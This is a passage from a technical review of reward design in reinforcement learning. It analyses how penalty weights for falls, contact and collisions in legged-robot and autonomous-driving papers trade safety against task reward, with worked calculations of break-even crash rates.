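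A bigger gap is that the study had no comparison group who designed rewards by a different method. Booth and colleagues also don't report whether people's final rewards were valid more or less often than their first ones. P25's mistake came from how they reasoned about states, and they could have made it without any iteration. So although tuning often failed to catch such errors, we can't tell from this study whether it causes them.

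Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes, correcting one's idea of the task and adjusting shaping that is kept separate from the real reward. The Hungry Thirsty experiment left little room for either. Participants had no need to correct their idea of the task because the researchers had fixed the metric. They also could not fully separate shaping from the real reward because the software accepted only one set of four numbers, although they could still judge the agent by the separate plot of the task metric.

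Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Knox similarly suggests plotting the true return next to the shaped return. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is getting better at earning the shaping rewards but worse at the task. For a simulated running humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* found potential-based shaping substantially more robust than ordinary shaping and therefore easier to tune.

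Hand tuning is easiest to defend for hints, which are terms meant only to guide learning, when an independent measure of success exists. It is harder to defend for a collision penalty, which is part of how the designer specifies the goal. Suppose a simulated car won't move, and an engineer halves the penalty. This corrects a mistake if the old penalty overstated how bad a collision is, but if the algorithm was just struggling to learn, the engineer has accepted more risk to make training easier. The code change is the same either way, so a later reader would need a record of the reason to know which happened.

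### Beyond the grid world

The percentages from the human study are a poor guide to safety work in industry. They come from one toy task, participants who were almost all students, and hour-long sessions in which training a single neural-network agent took 3 to 11 minutes. Professionals with months to work would catch some of these errors, but they would also have many more chances to tune a reward to one set-up.

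Participants in Hungry Thirsty had an exact task metric and could watch it on a graph, yet more than half still submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. Real safety terms are probably harder to tune, because teams that build physical robots may have no agreed number for how much risk is acceptable. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not readily apply to such tasks.

No one appears to have repeated the 30-person study in full, but several later experiments test parts of it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners picked the better of two Hungry Thirsty rewards 65% of the time without extra help, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The researchers judged the rewards by averaging results over three algorithms and many settings, so the right answer didn't depend on a single combination. This supports the idea that experienced people struggle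 to predict behaviour from a reward's numbers. However, Booth and Knox co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, five of the 11 practitioners worked without the study's alignment score, which measures how well a reward agrees with an expert's preferences. They adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, those figures are possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. The practitioners couldn't train an agent while tuning, however, so the result is better evidence about setting weights by reasoning than about the full trial-and-error loop.

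Faster feedback might help. In *LiveTune*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues (2024) let seven people change the Hungry Thirsty reward while the agent was still learning. Only three of the seven met Booth's definition of an expert. Their agents averaged 86.5 non-hungry steps, compared with 5.1 for agents trained with the same algorithm in Booth's data. The gap is large, but the figures come from two separate studies, one of which used a larger grid for some participants. An agent trained this way also learns from a sequence of rewards, so publishing only the last one would not be enough for readers to reproduce it.

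Research on automated tuning gives some indirect support for the link between rewards and algorithm settings. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tuned the reward and the settings together, using the algorithms PPO and SAC. The joint search significantly beat the baseline in two of four environments and was competitive in the other two. That fits Booth's suggestion that fixing the reward first and then tuning everything else may miss better combinations.

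The closest evidence on penalties comes from Seo and colleagues' work on humanoid robots. They began with a reward that earlier developers had probably tuned for PPO. It produced a natural walk in simulation with PPO, but with their own algorithm, FastTD3, the robot jerked its arms so abruptly that they judged the gait unfit for a real machine. Strengthening the penalty terms gave a smooth walk. But when they trained PPO with the stronger penalties, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

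Seo and colleagues tuned one reward for PPO and another for FastTD3, and each worked with its own algorithm but failed with the other, as Booth's definition would predict. They show this for only one simulated robot and judge the gaits by eye, without measuring falls or forces. Even so, someone who switched from PPO to FastTD3 and kept the same penalty weights would have got a robot with a rougher gait.

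## How do robotics teams set penalties for falls, contact and motor strain?

Teams that train walking robots often start from a published reward, adjust its weights and retrain until the gait looks right in simulation, then adjust the weights again if the real robot doesn't move as intended. Their papers usually print the weights, so walking robots are the easiest place to see how engineers penalize falls, contact and motor strain. But the penalty used in training can differ from the printed weight, because the code may phase it in gradually or cancel it on the steps where it would matter most.

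### A weight table, term by term

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Training took under 20 minutes, and they released the code as legged_gym. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which modifies the algorithm SAC to match PPO on walking robots, lists reward weights for ANYmal and the Unitree G1, a humanoid. The table compares the main terms. Each number multiplies the quantity on the left at every time step.

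| Term | ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal, *Bridging the Gap* | G1, *Bridging the Gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vertical speed, squared | −4 | −2 | none |
| Motor torque, squared | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | −0.00000015 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.001 | −0.00000025 | −0.000000125 |
| Action rate, squared | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
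| Each unwanted contact | −0.001 | −1 | none |
| Joint past its soft limit | none | none | −1 (ankles) |
| Falling | none | none | −200 |

The ANYmal robot earns a velocity-tracking reward of 1 when it moves exactly as commanded and 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second. The turning term raises the maximum tracking reward to 1.5 per step, so a penalty matters if it is sizeable compared with 1.5.

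**Torque.** The torque weight is small, but it multiplies a large number, the sum of the squared motor torques. ANYmal has 12 motors, and *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a maximum of 40 newton-metres per motor for an earlier version of the robot. If all 12 motors pushed that hard, the squared torques would add up to 19,200 and the 2021 penalty would be 0.38, a quarter of the tracking reward. Halving the torques would cut the penalty by three quarters, so gentle walking is penalised very little.

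The 2021 weight of 0.001 for joint acceleration seems too large. A joint accelerating at 50 radians per second squared, a plausible figure for a swinging leg, would incur a penalty of 2.5 in one step, more than the reward for perfect tracking. The 2026 weight is 4,000 times smaller. The older table may use different units or contain an error.

Rudin and colleagues count a collision when a knee or shank touches something or a foot hits a vertical surface. If the robot's base touches anything, that counts as a crash and the episode ends. If the published weight is right, the penalty for a knee collision is 0.001, nearly 400 times smaller than the penalty for a time step at full torque, even though the contact weight is 50 times the torque weight. The 2026 contact weight is 1,000 times larger, so the older figure may have the same problem as the one for acceleration. Checking the code as well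 as the paper would help establish what legged_gym penalised.

**Action rate.** This term penalises large changes in the commanded joint positions from one step to the next, which discourages jerky movement.

None of these terms refers to people, so none penalizes injuring a bystander, and the simulated terrain has no people in it. A bystander would still benefit from a robot that falls less often. The penalties on torque, acceleration and contact may protect the machine, but Rudin and colleagues give smoother, more natural motion as the reason for them. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) explicitly adds penalties to prevent behaviour that can damage the robot, including one to stop its thighs and calves from grazing the edges of stairs.

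### Contacts, joint limits and falls in recent papers

Recent papers differ in what they penalise and how much. *LocoWM* (2026), on a robot with legs and wheels, applies a penalty of 1 for each contact that doesn't involve a foot. *VIRGO* (2026), on a humanoid that handles objects, gives undesired contact a weight of 0.1 in some cases and 0 in others. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) trains a walking policy on only four terms, none of which penalises falls or contact: two are for tracking, one is for torque and one is for rocking of the base.

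Papers that use the same software can also describe different reward terms. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) used the default weights of Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-training framework, and describes a contact penalty for the Unitree Go2 quadruped. *Bridging the Gap*, which also used Isaac Lab's rewards unmodified, lists no contact penalty for the Go2. The two may have used different versions, but together they leave it unclear whether the "standard" Go2 reward penalizes thigh contact.

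The penalties that most clearly protect the machine apply to its joints. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which tested its quadruped on hardware, subtracts 100 for each joint at or beyond its position limit and 10 for each at or beyond its velocity limit. Perfect tracking adds 10 per step, so one step with one joint at its position limit cancels the reward from ten steps of perfect tracking. *VIRGO* penalizes a joint earlier, once it leaves the middle 90% of its range, which gives the robot an incentive to stay away from the limit.

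For falls, the weight is only part of the price. The G1 can earn at most 3 per step for tracking and takes 50 steps a second, so a penalty of 200 cancels about 1.3 seconds of perfect walking. *Thor* (2025), also on the G1, uses 450, but its tracking rewards are larger too and the penalty again cancels a little over a second. A fall also ends the episode, so the robot loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. *Bridging the Gap* uses a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC, which gives the following costs if the robot would otherwise have tracked perfectly and we ignore the smaller terms:

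| Robot and algorithm | Fall penalty | Lost future reward | Total cost of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, PPO | 200 | about 300 | about 500 |
| G1, SAC | 200 | about 100 | about 300 |
| ANYmal, PPO | 0 | about 150 | about 150 |
| ANYmal, SAC | 0 | about 50 | about 50 |

The same reward function therefore discourages falls less under SAC than under PPO. *Bridging the Gap* doesn't report fall rates, so it is unclear whether this led to more falls. It does report that high rewards on the G1 did not always mean natural movement, and suggests that the reward may need revisiting. Seo and colleagues had similar trouble when they moved a PPO reward to FastTD3.

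### Why a robot may prefer to fall

Early in training, a robot moves badly and collects more penalties than rewards. If it averages −0.5 per step, it would total −500 over a 20-second episode of 1,000 steps, but only −5 if a fall ended the episode after ten steps. Unless something else makes falling score worse than staying up, the robot will learn to fall as soon as possible.

Hwangbo and colleagues penalised the gap between a robot's actual and commanded speed. The usual penalty grows without limit as the gap grows, so an untrained robot could do better by falling and ending the episode. They used a bounded function instead, which limits how much a robot can be penalised while upright. They fixed the penalty for ending an episode at 1 and tuned the other penalties around it, since only the ratios between them matter.

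A blunter fix is to replace any negative total with zero. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, part of the manual for LeggedGym-Ex, a library derived from legged_gym, shows code that adds up the weighted terms and then optionally clips the sum at zero. The option is on by default in the library's *legged robot config*. With clipping, the struggling robot gets 0 per step whether it stays up or falls, and it can gain only by staying up long enough to earn a positive reward.

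Clipping also limits what a safety penalty can do. Suppose that in one step ANYmal earns 1.2 for tracking, loses 0.2 to torque and other small penalties, and pays for each unwanted contact:

| Contacts in the step | Total, penalty of 1 | Clipped, penalty of 1 | Clipped, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

When the code clips each step's total reward at zero, contact can lower that reward by at most the 1 that the robot would otherwise have earned. Once the first contact has brought the reward to zero, further contacts don't lower it, and neither does a tenfold increase in the penalty. If the robot is already stumbling, so that its other terms sum to −0.1, even the first contact has no effect. Clipping would also erase a fall penalty of 200, unless the code adds that penalty after the clip. An engineer who keeps raising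 the weight to reduce contacts could easily get no improvement and not know why.

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, were also concerned that a quadruped might give up its task or end the episode early when penalties overwhelmed the task reward. They multiplied the two instead of adding them:

total = task reward × exp(0.02 × penalties)

Penalties that sum to −10 leave the robot with 82% of its task reward, a sum of −50 leaves 37%, and −100 leaves 14%. The total reward stays positive, and unlike with clipping, every further contact reduces it as long as the task reward isn't zero. But the reduction is a share of the task reward, so a robot that is making little progress still loses little by hitting things.

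Penalties can make a robot hesitate as well as fall. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a robot at the end of the episode for reaching a target and penalises it along the way, mostly while it walks. Because later penalties are discounted, the robot does better if it puts off walking. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a one-second delay would cut the penalties for walking by about 40%. The paper added a penalty for stalling. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained on the tracking reward was too cautious and never crossed difficult terrain, so the paper added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. Because both papers added a term to counter this caution, the original penalties no longer show how cautious the finished robot will be.

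### Phasing penalties in

A robot can also avoid the cost of movement by not moving. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that low penalties on torque and joint speed produce unnatural motion, while high ones produce a robot that stands still. Their solution was to begin with weak penalties and strengthen them during training. They multiplied every cost except the main objective by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and changed after each training iteration:

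new k = (old k)^0.997

The factor that scales the penalties reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. When the penalties near full strength, the robot can already walk, and it can reduce its torque by walking more gently. The final penalty weights may be the same as in a run without a schedule, but training is less likely to produce a robot that just stands still.

Hwangbo and colleagues used the same schedule for a policy that gets ANYmal back on its feet after a fall. The schedule scaled the penalties for hard impacts on the robot's body and for collisions between its parts, so the robot first learned to get up and then learned to do so gently.

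When a schedule phases in the penalties, the published weights are harder to interpret because training can stop before they apply in full. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend choosing a rate that brings the multiplier k to about 0.9 or higher by the end of training, which takes roughly 810 iterations with their settings. A run that stopped after 500 iterations would finish with safety penalties at 76% of the published values.

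Some teams change penalty weights during training. *LocoWM* raises its penalty on vertical speed from 2 to 10 between the first and second stages, while its contact penalty stays at 1 throughout.

### A collision penalty 50 times as large

The obvious way to stop a robot from passing too close to obstacles is to increase the penalty for collisions. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* tested this with a simulated arm that reaches past two pillars and can pass through them. The arm's policy can learn roughly where the pillars stand, because the layout never changes, but it cannot observe their radius or their small random movements. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm during training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

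The study raised the penalty for each step inside a pillar from 0.2 to 5 and then 10, or 25 and 50 times as much, and trained ten policies with different random seeds at each value. Another group of policies kept the 0.2 penalty but also lost reward whenever the arm came within 80 mm of a pillar, and lost more the closer it got. A trial counts as a safe success if the arm reaches its goal without touching a pillar.

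| Reward | Seeds | Average clearance in training layout | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 plus proximity term | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The 25-fold increase made no visible difference to clearance. The 50-fold increase helped some policies, but only two of the ten kept a safe success rate of at least 50% with the largest pillars, compared with all 30 policies that had the proximity term.

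A collision penalty treats a path that misses by 1 mm the same as one that misses by 50 mm. Each step also subtracts 0.05 from the reward, so the shortest path that misses scores best, and it runs close to the pillar. Raising the collision penalty doesn't change that ranking. The largest penalty may have increased clearance somewhat because the pillars drift by up to 15 mm, making a very close pass risky even in training, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

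With the original pillars, the 50-fold penalty looked like an improvement because it cut the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0%. The proximity term's advantage in safe success over the original reward was not statistically significant at that pillar size. A team that tested only on the obstacles used in training could have accepted any of the four rewards.

The study tried only two larger penalties, with one learning algorithm, and does not rule out that a still larger one would work. It also notes that a very large penalty might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The results all come from one simulated task with no physical contact. Engineers also have to choose a weight for the proximity term. Doubling it from 1.5 to 3 prevented three of ten policies from learning to reach the goal, and even at 1.5 the term lengthened the arm's path by about 19%.

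### How much tuning, and what hardware changes

Few teams report how long they spent setting their weights. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days of design and tuning for each walking task. The policy for getting up after a fall took about a week. Standing up was no harder to learn than the other tasks, but high impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts were not intuitive to express as costs, and the team had to adjust the cost function several times. The person who trained this policy had never worked with a real robot, which also contributed to the delay.

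They don't report how many training runs they did, but their computing times suggest a limit. Training on a personal computer took four hours for walking and eleven for getting up. One machine running nonstop could complete at most 12 full walking runs in two days, or 15 getting-up runs in a week. The method that Rudin and colleagues published two years later takes 20 minutes per run, which would allow 144 runs in two days. Faster training makes it practical to try many more safety weights, but it also gives a team more chances to fit those weights to one simulator.

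Rudin and colleagues say only that they tuned the weights after seeing faults such as a dragging leg or a body held too high or too low. The tuned policy respected their constraints well enough to transfer to the physical robot, where they sent its outputs straight to the motors without further filtering or constraint checks. A policy trained this way is a compromise between its reward terms, and *CaT* (2024) points out that it is not guaranteed to satisfy constraints in every situation. This is one reason some researchers train walking robots under explicit constraints.

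Teams can sometimes reuse the same weights on another robot. Rudin and colleagues reused theirs for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm, and got very similar performance. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalties, among other changes. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

According to Margolis and Agrawal, when a real robot fails, researchers commonly retune its auxiliary rewards by hand, such as those for smoothness and foot clearance, and have to repeat this for every new task. One set of weights may not be enough even for a single robot. Their quadruped could sprint on slippery ground by taking quick steps, but it had to take slower steps and lift its feet high to climb stairs. Margolis and Agrawal trained a single policy that accepts settings such as step frequency and body height, so an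 operator can adjust the gait on the spot without retraining.

A hardware test can also lead a team to loosen a limit. ANYmal's getting-up policy worked on its first attempt on the real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues then relaxed the constraints on joint velocity, which raised the success rate to 100% in tests from nine starting positions but gave up some protection against fast movement. They don't say how far they relaxed the constraints or whether they measured the effect on the motors.

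In other cases, the main problem lay outside the reward. Hwangbo and colleagues trained two more policies, changing only the simulated motors. One policy used idealised motors and the other used a conventional engineering model. On the real robot, neither could take a single step without falling. Rudin and colleagues found that their robot's imperfect map of the terrain made it less reliable at high speed, so they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, an account of the Asimov humanoid, reports that reward changes alone did not make the walking policy usable on hardware. The team also had to bring its models of the motors, timing and sensor inputs closer to the real machine. Asimov's reward drew heavily on open-source humanoid projects, and such borrowing was also common in Booth's survey.

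If an engineer raises a penalty after every fall, the robot could move more cautiously and still fall, because the simulator models the motors inaccurately.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the writing and adjusting of reward functions. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots. They trained a policy on each version and gave the results back to GPT-4 to revise the code. Their follow-up, *DrEureka* (2024), was aimed at real robots. Its prompt included a safety instruction asking for behaviour suitable for a physical machine, and the language model also chose how much to vary simulated properties such as friction. The later methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* automate the same loop in different ways.

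A safety instruction in words has to be turned into a number. If the language model responds by adding a torque penalty of 0.0001, that penalty sets the trade-off between speed and motor strain, just as one chosen by an engineer would. People still have to decide which harms to mention, which metric to use to rank the candidates, and whether the winning policy is fit to run on a robot.

The choice of metric matters most, because an automated search selects the policies that score well on it. A search that ranked policies by the benchmark's own reward would have kept the one that made the care robot press painfully hard on its patient's arm, unless someone had added contact force to the metric or watched the robot at work.

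## What risk do collision penalties in driving research accept?

Knox and colleagues calculated how nine published reward functions for driving would score three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash above staying parked. The other two scored it lower, but would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed about once a kilometre or more. All nine would score driving above parking even for a car that crashed as often as the researchers estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does. Later driving rewards are often simpler, and some come from carmakers' research labs, but some still fail the same test.

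### Eight checks on a reward function

The audit first appeared in 2021, with a journal version in 2023, and covered the 19 driving papers described earlier. Knox and colleagues reconstructed the full reward for the 10 papers they studied closely, and proposed eight checks for common flaws in a reward:

1. Does it contain hints that could change which behaviour scores best?
2. Does it rank any pair of trips in the opposite order from people?
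3. Does it accept more risk than people would?
4. Does it contain a loophole that trained policies exploit?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did its designers tune it by trial and error?
8. Does the paper leave out details that define the task?

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 is flawed, while failing any other check is only a warning. Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and hand-tuning and missing details were also widespread.

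The hints included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking other vehicles. One team that trained cars in a racing game acknowledged that its cars took poor lines partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Most of the closely studied papers with shaping compared their policies on measures other than the return. If such a policy often collides, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or successfully maximised a reward that tolerates collisions.

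### Crash halfway or stay parked?

Knox and colleagues tested how each reward function ranked two trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it sets off and is certain to crash. They presumed any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the return for both trips in nine of the ten papers. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible. They ignored discounting, assumed good driving until the crash, and estimated missing details such as the length of the route.

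The table gives their results. The last column shows each collision penalty divided by the reward for a second of good driving, which is the number of seconds of good driving a car would need to make up for the penalty.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip | Driving that earns back the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | no penalty |
| Town driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 0.17 s |
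| Motorway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | 0.33 s |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 0.2 s |
| Town driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.1 s |
| Town driving (original CARLA reward) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | a millionth of a second |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | 6.7 s |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | driving earns nothing |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | driving earns nothing |

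(For LeTS-Drive, the appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The figure of −2,342 follows from the published formula and reproduces the break-even probability that the appendix reports.)

In most of the seven rewards that score the crash above staying parked, the car earns points many times a second but loses points for a collision only once. CIRL, the reward by Liang and colleagues and the only fully specified one in the audit, gives a car 60 points every tenth of a second at 60 km/h and takes away 100 if it hits a pedestrian. The collision penalty would have had to exceed 17,000 for this crash to score below staying parked.

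The original CARLA reward gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, if damage runs from 0 to 1 as Knox and colleagues assume. The simulator may have reported damage on a larger scale, which would increase the penalty, but the damage figure would have to exceed 25 million for the crash to score below staying parked.

The reward used with a motion planner has a collision penalty of 50 points, which is not negligible, but the car also loses points at every step it drives below its desired speed. A car that stays parked for the full six-minute time limit loses more than 3,700 points, so almost any drive scores higher, including one that ends in a crash.

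One of the nine reward functions is for a racing game, which nobody would judge by real-world safety standards. Of the other eight, six fail the test. All nine do give a completed trip more reward than a crash, so they favor avoiding a crash when doing so sacrifices no other reward. The test shows which choice each reward function favors when a car can't yet drive safely and the better choice is not to drive.

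### Turning returns into kilometres per collision

Real driving always carries some risk, so a more useful question is how much risk a reward accepts before it favours staying parked. Suppose a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes. At the indifference point, driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

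p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

A car at this point completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. The trip that ends in the crash covers half a route, so for a route of length L,

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

On a 10 km route, a reward might give 100 for a completed trip, −50 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Driving and parking then score equally when the car's chance of completing a trip is p = 50/150, or one third. At that rate the car averages 0.5 completed trips per crash, so the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per collision. This reward passes the crash-or-parked test, but driving still scores higher on average than parking for a car that crashes on just under two trips in three.

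The break-even point also depends on the score for staying parked. If the designer adds a penalty of 40 for not moving, the break-even point falls from 10 km per collision to 5.7 km. With the same collision penalty, the car can then crash about 75% more often per kilometre before staying parked scores better.

Suppose the designer wants staying parked to score higher than driving unless the car can drive 800,000 km (about half a million miles) per collision. At that rate, the car would complete 79,999.5 trips per crash, earning 100 points for each. If staying parked again scores 0, a crash has to score −7,999,950. A designer who started at −50 would have to double the penalty more than 17 times to get there.

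Only two of the nine rewards have an indifference point, because under the other seven driving scores higher than not driving even when a crash is certain. The junction reward breaks even at a success probability of p = 0.83, or about five successful turns per crash. The turn is about 20 metres long, so this is 0.11 km per collision. LeTS-Drive breaks even at p = 0.96, or about 25 successes per crash. Its route is 40 metres long, so this is 1.02 km per collision.

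Knox and colleagues compared these figures with US crash statistics. They took the crash rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest per kilometre of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to represent a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. Even the reward function in LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine, would accept a crash rate 2,000 times the resulting rate.

The comparison is rough, and in some ways it overstates the risk these rewards accept. Turning at a junction or driving through a crowd is more dangerous than driving an average stretch of road. If a car met one LeTS-Drive situation per kilometre and never crashed anywhere else, the break-even point would rise to about 26 km per collision, which is still about 80 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. The human figures also count only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every contact. Adjusting for this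 would narrow the gap further, but closing it would require about 80 contacts for every reported crash.

### Would a large penalty stop the car from learning?

Engineers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large, the algorithm may correctly learn that the car scores better at its current skill by never moving. It then gathers no experience from which to improve.

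In the earlier example, where the crash return is −8 million, a car that crashed on one trip in 1,000 would average about −7,900 per trip, even though it would drive nearly 10,000 km between crashes. It would score much higher by staying parked. Its crash rate would have to fall another 80-fold before driving scored better, and until then the reward would discourage it from driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision weight and raise it as the car improves, until it reflects the real tolerance for risk. They argue that designers who set lenient penalties confuse how bad a collision is with how strongly the penalty affects training. Only the effect on training depends on how good the current policy is.

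They did not test this, and listed it as work for others. The schedules that make penalties easier for walking robots to learn are encouraging, but they increase the penalties much less. Hwangbo's schedule started the penalties at 30% of their final size, so they roughly tripled. In the 10 km example, the collision penalty would have to grow from 100 to about 8 million. Near the end of such a schedule, crashes would also be so rare that most batches of training data would contain none, and a batch with one would produce an enormous correction.

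The objection therefore explains why a small penalty can be useful in training, but it doesn't make the penalty a statement of acceptable risk. A paper that uses a small penalty could state whether it is meant as a training aid or as a judgment about acceptable risk.

### A paper that says safety "clearly dominates"

The same arithmetic applies to newer papers. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Chen (2025) trained a small simulated robot car to get out of narrow dead ends by shuffling forwards and backwards. The reward gives +500 for reaching the exit, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash, plus small bonuses at every step for moving, turning and heading towards the exit. According to the paper, "safety clearly dominates" with these values because the penalties for crashes and collisions are far larger than any gain from the bonuses.

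Leaving out the bonuses, a robot that does nothing scores 0. If each attempt ends in either the exit or a crash, the break-even point is

0 = p·500 + (1 − p)·(−500)

so p is 50%. The reward favours trying to escape as long as the robot crashes on fewer than half of its attempts.

This assumes that a crash ends the attempt, but the paper doesn't state this or define how a crash differs from a collision. If a collision ended the attempt, the robot would lose only 100 points, and the break-even success rate would fall to 17%. However, the trained robot touched obstacles an average of 5.14 times per test, so contact did not always end the attempt. If the reward function subtracted 100 points for each contact, the average loss would be 514 points, which would cancel the whole reward for escaping.

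The claim about bonuses is true for a single step, where they total at most about 5.6 points. Over an attempt of up to 500 steps, a robot that kept moving at full speed with its wheels fully turned could collect about 2,300 points without reaching the exit, more than four times the reward for reaching it. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces this to about 455, still close to the value of escaping. A real dead end may leave too little room for such a manoeuvre. The trained robot escaped in 72% of tests, so the loophole evidently did not dominate its behaviour.

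A collision here could damage a small robot and its sensors, and a 50% failure rate may be acceptable for a chance to escape. But the penalties outweigh only the bonuses, not the reward for reaching the goal, and whether the robot should take a risk depends on how the penalties compare with that reward.

### Simpler rewards with small collision penalties

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, moved away from weighted sums of many terms. They trained a driving policy that receives the true positions of everything around it, and rewarded it for one thing, the percentage of the route completed. The reward at each step is

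r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit and lower if it doesn't, so breaking a rule reduces the reward for progress. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode. T is an extra penalty applied when the episode ends, set to 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 for everything else.

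A perfect drive earns 100, a crash halfway earns 49 and staying parked earns 0, so this reward also ranks the crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a car early in training isn't penalised for setting off. Most of the points lost in a collision come from missing the rest of the route. A crash at the start loses 101 points, but a crash after 90% of the route loses only 11, even if the car hits someone just as hard.

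They point out that the best possible policy under this reward also gets the best driving score on their benchmark, since both are highest for a complete route without infractions. That is an advantage over a reward full of hints, but it tells us less about imperfect policies, and every policy trained so far is imperfect. Knox and colleagues found a related problem when they considered rewarding the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second service.

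The experiments give some evidence on why cars get stuck. Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with one from Roach, an earlier system that adds up terms for speed, position and direction. They varied the size of the mini-batch, the amount of data used in each learning update. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with every infraction.

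| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch and the Roach reward, the policy learned not to drive on many routes, because a stationary car still scored well for position and direction. The car also earned reward for standing still at a red light, so some policies learned to sit through a green light and wait for the next red one. Rewards for behaviour that looks good can therefore make a car freeze, just as a heavy collision penalty can.

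Training on 30 times as much data raised CaRL's driving score from 31 to 64. A hand-written planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73. The collision penalty stayed at 1 while the data increased, which suggests that it was not the main limit on performance.

#### Work from carmakers' labs

Two 2026 papers with authors at carmakers start from policies that have already learned to imitate good driving, one of the remedies that Knox and colleagues proposed. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, models its rewards on CaRL's. Its system simulates several possible paths for two seconds each and scores them. Full progress earns 8 points per tenth of a second. The first collision deducts 40 points at a standstill and 60 at 18 km/h or faster, equal to the points earned in half to three quarters of a second of full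 progress.

Suppose one path makes full progress for a second and then hits something at 18 km/h or more, while another stays still. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, and counting no progress after the impact, the crash scores about 24 and standing still scores 0. At half the progress, the crash would score about −12, which is worse than standing still. So the faster the car covers its route before the impact, the more this reward favors crashing over standing still.

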